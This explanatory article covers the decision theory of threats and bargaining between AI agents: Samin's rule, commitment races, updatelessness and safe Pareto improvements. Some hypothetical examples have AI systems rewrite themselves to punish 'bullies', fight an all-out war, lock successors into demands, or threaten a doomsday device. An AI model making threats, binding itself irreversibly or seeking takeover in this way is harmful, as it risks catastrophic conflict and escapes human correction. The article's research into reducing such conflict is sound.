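If the cost of a crash is 10, a target who swerves 97% of the time gives the other driver 4.55, more than twice the fair payoff. To avoid encouraging threats, the target has to swerve just under 80% of the time. A target who knows only that the cost is between 10 and 100 has to swerve at that same rate to be sure of not encouraging threats. Its expected loss is then five times what it would be if it knew the cost was 100.

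The rule also changes what an opponent should pretend. In ordinary Chicken, drivers try to seem indifferent to death. But if the target follows Samin's rule, a driver who would lose only 10 in a crash does better by pretending to be terrified of crashing, because the target then swerves more often.

### Offers that come back

Refusing an offer penalises the proposer only if the refusal is final. Otherwise, a proposer can demand a 9:1 split, fall back to 5:5 if refused, and earn $7 on average. A proposer could also start with the worst possible offer and improve it one step at a time. A responder that judged each offer separately would almost certainly accept an unfair one.

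Samin suggested that the responder could handle such a proposer by rejecting the first offer and explaining the policy. Alternatively, the responder can reject every early offer and make counteroffers that would give it more than a fair share, until the proposer stops improving its offers. The responder then randomises whether to accept the last one.

Neither method settles the case of a proposer who returns with a second offer for an honest reason, such as new information about the value of the goods. Both sides lose a good trade if the responder refuses to reopen talks, but always reopening them encourages low first offers. Samin's post and its comments contain no policy that allows honest second offers without being exploitable.

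Also randomising whether to reopen talks would reduce the conflict without removing it. Suppose a proposer offers $4 and will return with $5 if the responder refuses. If the responder accepts the second offer with probability r, it can accept the first with a probability just under (5 − 5r)/(6 − 5r). A responder that never reopens talks can accept the $4 about 83% of the time. Reopening them half the time lowers this to 71%, and a proposer who comes back for an honest reason still loses the trade half the time. Always reopening them lowers the acceptance rate for the $4 to zero.

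## Would threateners stop, or would they commit first?

So far, the threatener has looked at the target's policy before deciding whether a demand would benefit it. But a threatener could also commit to the demand before looking. If the target gives in because the demand can no longer change, the threatener gains by committing first, and both sides have a reason to commit even earlier.

### The race to commit

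Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described this contest as a danger for "consequentialists", by which he meant agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they adapt to the incentives others set up. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Concern for reputation often restrains them, but not when the stakes are high enough.

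An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about the other on its own timeline and yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. An agent can therefore get ahead by committing before it has thought much about its opponent.

Committing first is dangerous if both sides do it. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war, although each only meant to protect itself.

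Kokotajlo replied that even capable agents, who might be expected to see this coming, may make their most important commitments while they are still fairly ignorant. They would all benefit from learning more before anyone committed, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less. He compared this to a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

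### Why hurrying might gain nothing

Samin argues that an early commitment need not change the target's response. A responder who follows his rule accepts an offer of $4 with the same probability whether the proposer just chose it or committed to it last year, so the proposer gains nothing by committing early. Samin concludes that aliens and AIs would usually coordinate, with almost no commitment races.

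Yudkowsky had made the same argument about the Ultimatum Game in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. In his view, races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He didn't count an agent who reasons like Yudkowsky as a consequentialist in his narrow sense, and he expected agents that deserve to be called rational to handle such cases well. He was less confident about the AI systems people will actually build. They might learn the narrower reasoning from their designers or their surroundings, and get caught in a race to commit before they could improve on it.

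Wei Dai was more doubtful. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory, even informally. He found it plausible that the solution is for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can, or some messy mixture of racing and trading.

### What the threatener has to know

Samin's rule deters a threatener only if the threatener knows the target's policy and responds to it. Threateners can't know a target's policy if they can't tell targets apart. In Yudkowsky's example with doves, a few lenient responders were enough to make low offers profitable.

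The same problem is worse in Samin's version of Chicken. Suppose some drivers always swerve, the rest share another policy, and an opponent can't tell which is which. If enough drivers always swerve, the opponent does better by locking the wheel against everyone than by agreeing to a coin toss with everyone. This illustrative calculation gives the share above which that happens.

| Policy of the other drivers | What the opponent expects from locking the wheel against them | Share who always swerve, above which locking pays |
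|---|---|---|
| Swerve 97% of the time | 1.85 | about 5% (1 in 21) |
| Swerve 95% of the time | −0.25 | about 43% (3 in 7) |
| Never swerve | −100 | about 97% (34 in 35) |

Under Samin's rule, a threatener who guesses wrong about the target loses only 0.15 compared with being fair. A few targets who give in are enough to make up for that loss. Swerving 95% of the time gives much better protection, but the target loses more if a threatener locks the wheel anyway.

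Drivers also face a free-rider problem. If opponents know only how drivers behave on average, one driver's policy hardly affects how many threats that driver receives. A driver who follows the rule takes the whole risk of a crash, while the deterrence benefits everyone. A logical decision theorist could answer that drivers who reason alike are in effect choosing together, but this helps only to the extent that they do reason alike.

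Agents can also refuse to learn about each other. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that in a game of chicken, a driver can counter an opponent who throws out the steering wheel by wearing a blindfold, because a commitment can't influence somebody who doesn't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. But a threatener can also wear a blindfold, and then the target's chosen probability of giving in can't influence the threatener either.

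### Threateners can ignore policies too

A commenter on Samin's post turned this into a general objection. The target wants a response, and the threatener a demand, that doesn't depend on the other's policy, so that the other has to adapt. They seem to face the same decision, and the incentive argument seems to work equally well for both.

The calculation below illustrates the objection using Samin's Chicken payoffs. It doesn't come from Samin or his critics. Each cell gives the target's payoff first. A threatener who "commits only if it pays" looks at the target's policy and locks the wheel only if doing so would get a higher payoff than the fair coin toss.

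| | Threatener always commits | Threatener commits only if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Target always swerves** | −1, 5 | −1, 5 |
| **Target follows the 97% rule** | −3.97, 1.85 | 2, 2 |
| **Target swerves if the threatener always commits, and otherwise follows the rule** | −1, 5 | 2, 2 |

A pair of policies is stable if neither side would gain by changing its own policy alone. Samin's outcome, in which the target follows the rule and the threatener commits only if it would gain by it, is stable and gives both sides 2. But it is also stable for the target to always swerve and the threatener to always commit. In that case, a target who switched to the rule would drop from −1 to −3.97, and the threatener already gets the most it can.

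If only the first two rows were possible, the threatener would have no good reason to always commit, since it would never do better that way and would do slightly worse against the rule. In the third row, the target adapts to the threatener. This seems to combine the advantages of the first two rows, but it gives the threatener 5 for always committing and only 2 for being responsive. A threatener who always commits therefore gains 3 against each target who adapts and loses 0.15 against each target who follows the rule, so it does better overall if more than one target in 21 adapts.

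DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), makes the same objection to what he calls the Fair Policy. An agent following this policy commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. He argues that the policy solves bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses whatever policy does best against it. The second assumption is doubtful because the target refuses to adapt for fear of being exploited, and the other side may refuse for the same reason.

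DiGiovanni doesn't expect agents to converge on the Fair Policy either. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. The most effective way to bargain also depends on the opponent, so agents who have met different opponents may learn different methods.

A threatener could also put pressure on the target's idea of fairness. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, one commenter imagined a player who checks what the target considers fair and punishes it more harshly the further this is from the player's own view. A target who adapted would then change its idea of fairness. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents won't play in a way that rewards an opponent for trying to be more sophisticated than they are. Against an opponent who insists on this, he would refuse every offer below $9. The commenter answered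 that this is already a view about fairness, only at a higher level, and asked why most superintelligences should share it. A target who refuses also loses whatever it was offered.

### Does being updateless help?

DiGiovanni grants that being updateless could protect an agent from some hasty commitments, such as one made only because it overlooked a fairer way to divide the gains. But when two updateless agents both avoid responding to each other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken simultaneously. Each has a reason to go straight if it expected the other to swerve, and they may have started with different expectations.

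To commit first, threateners would have to be more confident that the other side will give in when conflict would be worse for them. With Samin's payoffs, going straight is better than swerving only for a driver who is more than about 95% sure that the other will swerve. If a crash had a payoff of -10 for each driver instead of -100, about 64% would be enough. The risk that threateners commit first is therefore greater if they don't mind conflict much.

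Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with the decision theorist Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that agents face a trade-off between learning and keeping their bargaining power. In a game of chicken, a driver who watches the other driver and does the opposite never crashes, but an opponent who knows this can go straight and win. A driver who ignores the opponent can't be forced to swerve this way but might crash. Even trying to predict the opponent's move can raise the same problem, so an agent may be tempted to commit after very little thought.

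Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this description. An updateless agent reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. He allowed one exception, where another agent punishes it for having learned something, even though doing so leaves that other agent worse off.

Soto agreed, and said that he had caricatured updateless agents as scared of information to keep the post simple. His concern was whether an agent should let its later actions depend on what it learns. Doing so lets it avoid some conflicts but can also make it exploitable. It has to choose using its initial beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash. He had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would have compatible beliefs.

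Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem by itself. Getting better at Go helps a player beat humans, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter agents may get better both at coordinating and at tricking each other out of a larger share.

Yudkowsky answers the worry about staying ignorant, but his reply doesn't determine which of the stable outcomes in the table two updateless agents would reach. Other considerations favour the fair one. A wider range of agents would accept fair demands, so making them is less risky, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole. Kokotajlo pointed out that bullying is worthwhile only if enough of the others give in. It wastes resources against agents that have evolved or learned defences against exploitation, and those agents might gang up on a bully. These reasons to expect few threats depend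 on which agents exist and what they believe about one another.

### No theory yet yields the rule

Nobody has derived Samin's rule from a formal decision theory. A commenter on his post asked whether any version of logical decision theory would yield his results mathematically. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party, about a year earlier, that this was an open problem. Samin answered only that he would be moderately surprised if updateless or functional decision theory preferred a different policy. Yudkowsky had told Wei Dai that he was only describing properties he thought a solution needed.

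The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed removing the problem by having each agent avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

### Making conflict less costly

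Another approach is to accept that demands may clash and reduce the damage when they do. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over territory could hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

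The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. It gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible, but an opponent who knew this could safely demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional commitment.

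DiGiovanni argues that SPIs don't require the parties to agree on what is fair, whereas Samin's rule needs a fair payoff to aim for. In one of his examples, agent A always demands half the influence over a new AI's values. Agent B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With an SPI, they still disagree about what is fair and make the same demands, but if these clash, each tries to take over without the device, which does less harm.

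SPIs can also redirect threats. An agent could give its successor a surrogate goal, something extra to care about that doesn't matter to the original agent. If the successor gives in to threats against the surrogate goal as readily as to threats against the original one, and threats against the surrogate are slightly easier to carry out, the threatener has a reason to target the surrogate instead. Carrying out such a threat wouldn't harm anything the original agent cared about.

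*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when agents would choose an SPI for themselves. In its Scheduling Game, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time for the people they represent. The first slot gives the two people 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person might expect the other's assistant to yield, and so tell their own to insist on their favourite slot. The meeting then doesn't take place, even though the assistants can read each other's code.

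The proposed remedy is a renegotiation program. Each side's program works out what would happen if both sides followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow the original instructions. In the Scheduling Game, the players could fall back to the third slot and get 1 each.

Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player always weakly prefers a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Roughly, a player can safely offer a fallback that is no better for the opponent than giving in completely would be, because the opponent then has no reason to demand more in the hope of getting the fallback.

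In Samin's version of Chicken, that minimum is −1, the payoff for swerving while the other goes straight. Two drivers who handed control to such programs would each get at least −1 instead of −100 when their demands clashed. That minimum is well below the 2 each would expect from a coin toss. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that renegotiation can't always guarantee more than the minimum.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs that use promises whose violation others can detect by watching the game. For instance, players might promise not to use certain actions. They might also commit to what they will do in the real game after each possible result of a "token game", then announce their moves in the token game.

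Agents might not all agree to an SPI even if it would leave everyone better off. An agent may fear that being willing to take part will encourage others to bargain harder, or the agents may insist on different SPIs. DiGiovanni notes that the 2024 results assume that agents commit independently, can verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances, and don't expect those who reject the SPI to bargain harder against those who accept it. He adds that one of the 2024 algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

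An SPI can also encourage larger demands, because an agent that expects it to limit the damage from conflict might ask for 60% instead of 50%. If the other side then refuses to take part in the SPI, they may end up in a conflict that the smaller demand would have avoided. Timing may also matter, since DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.
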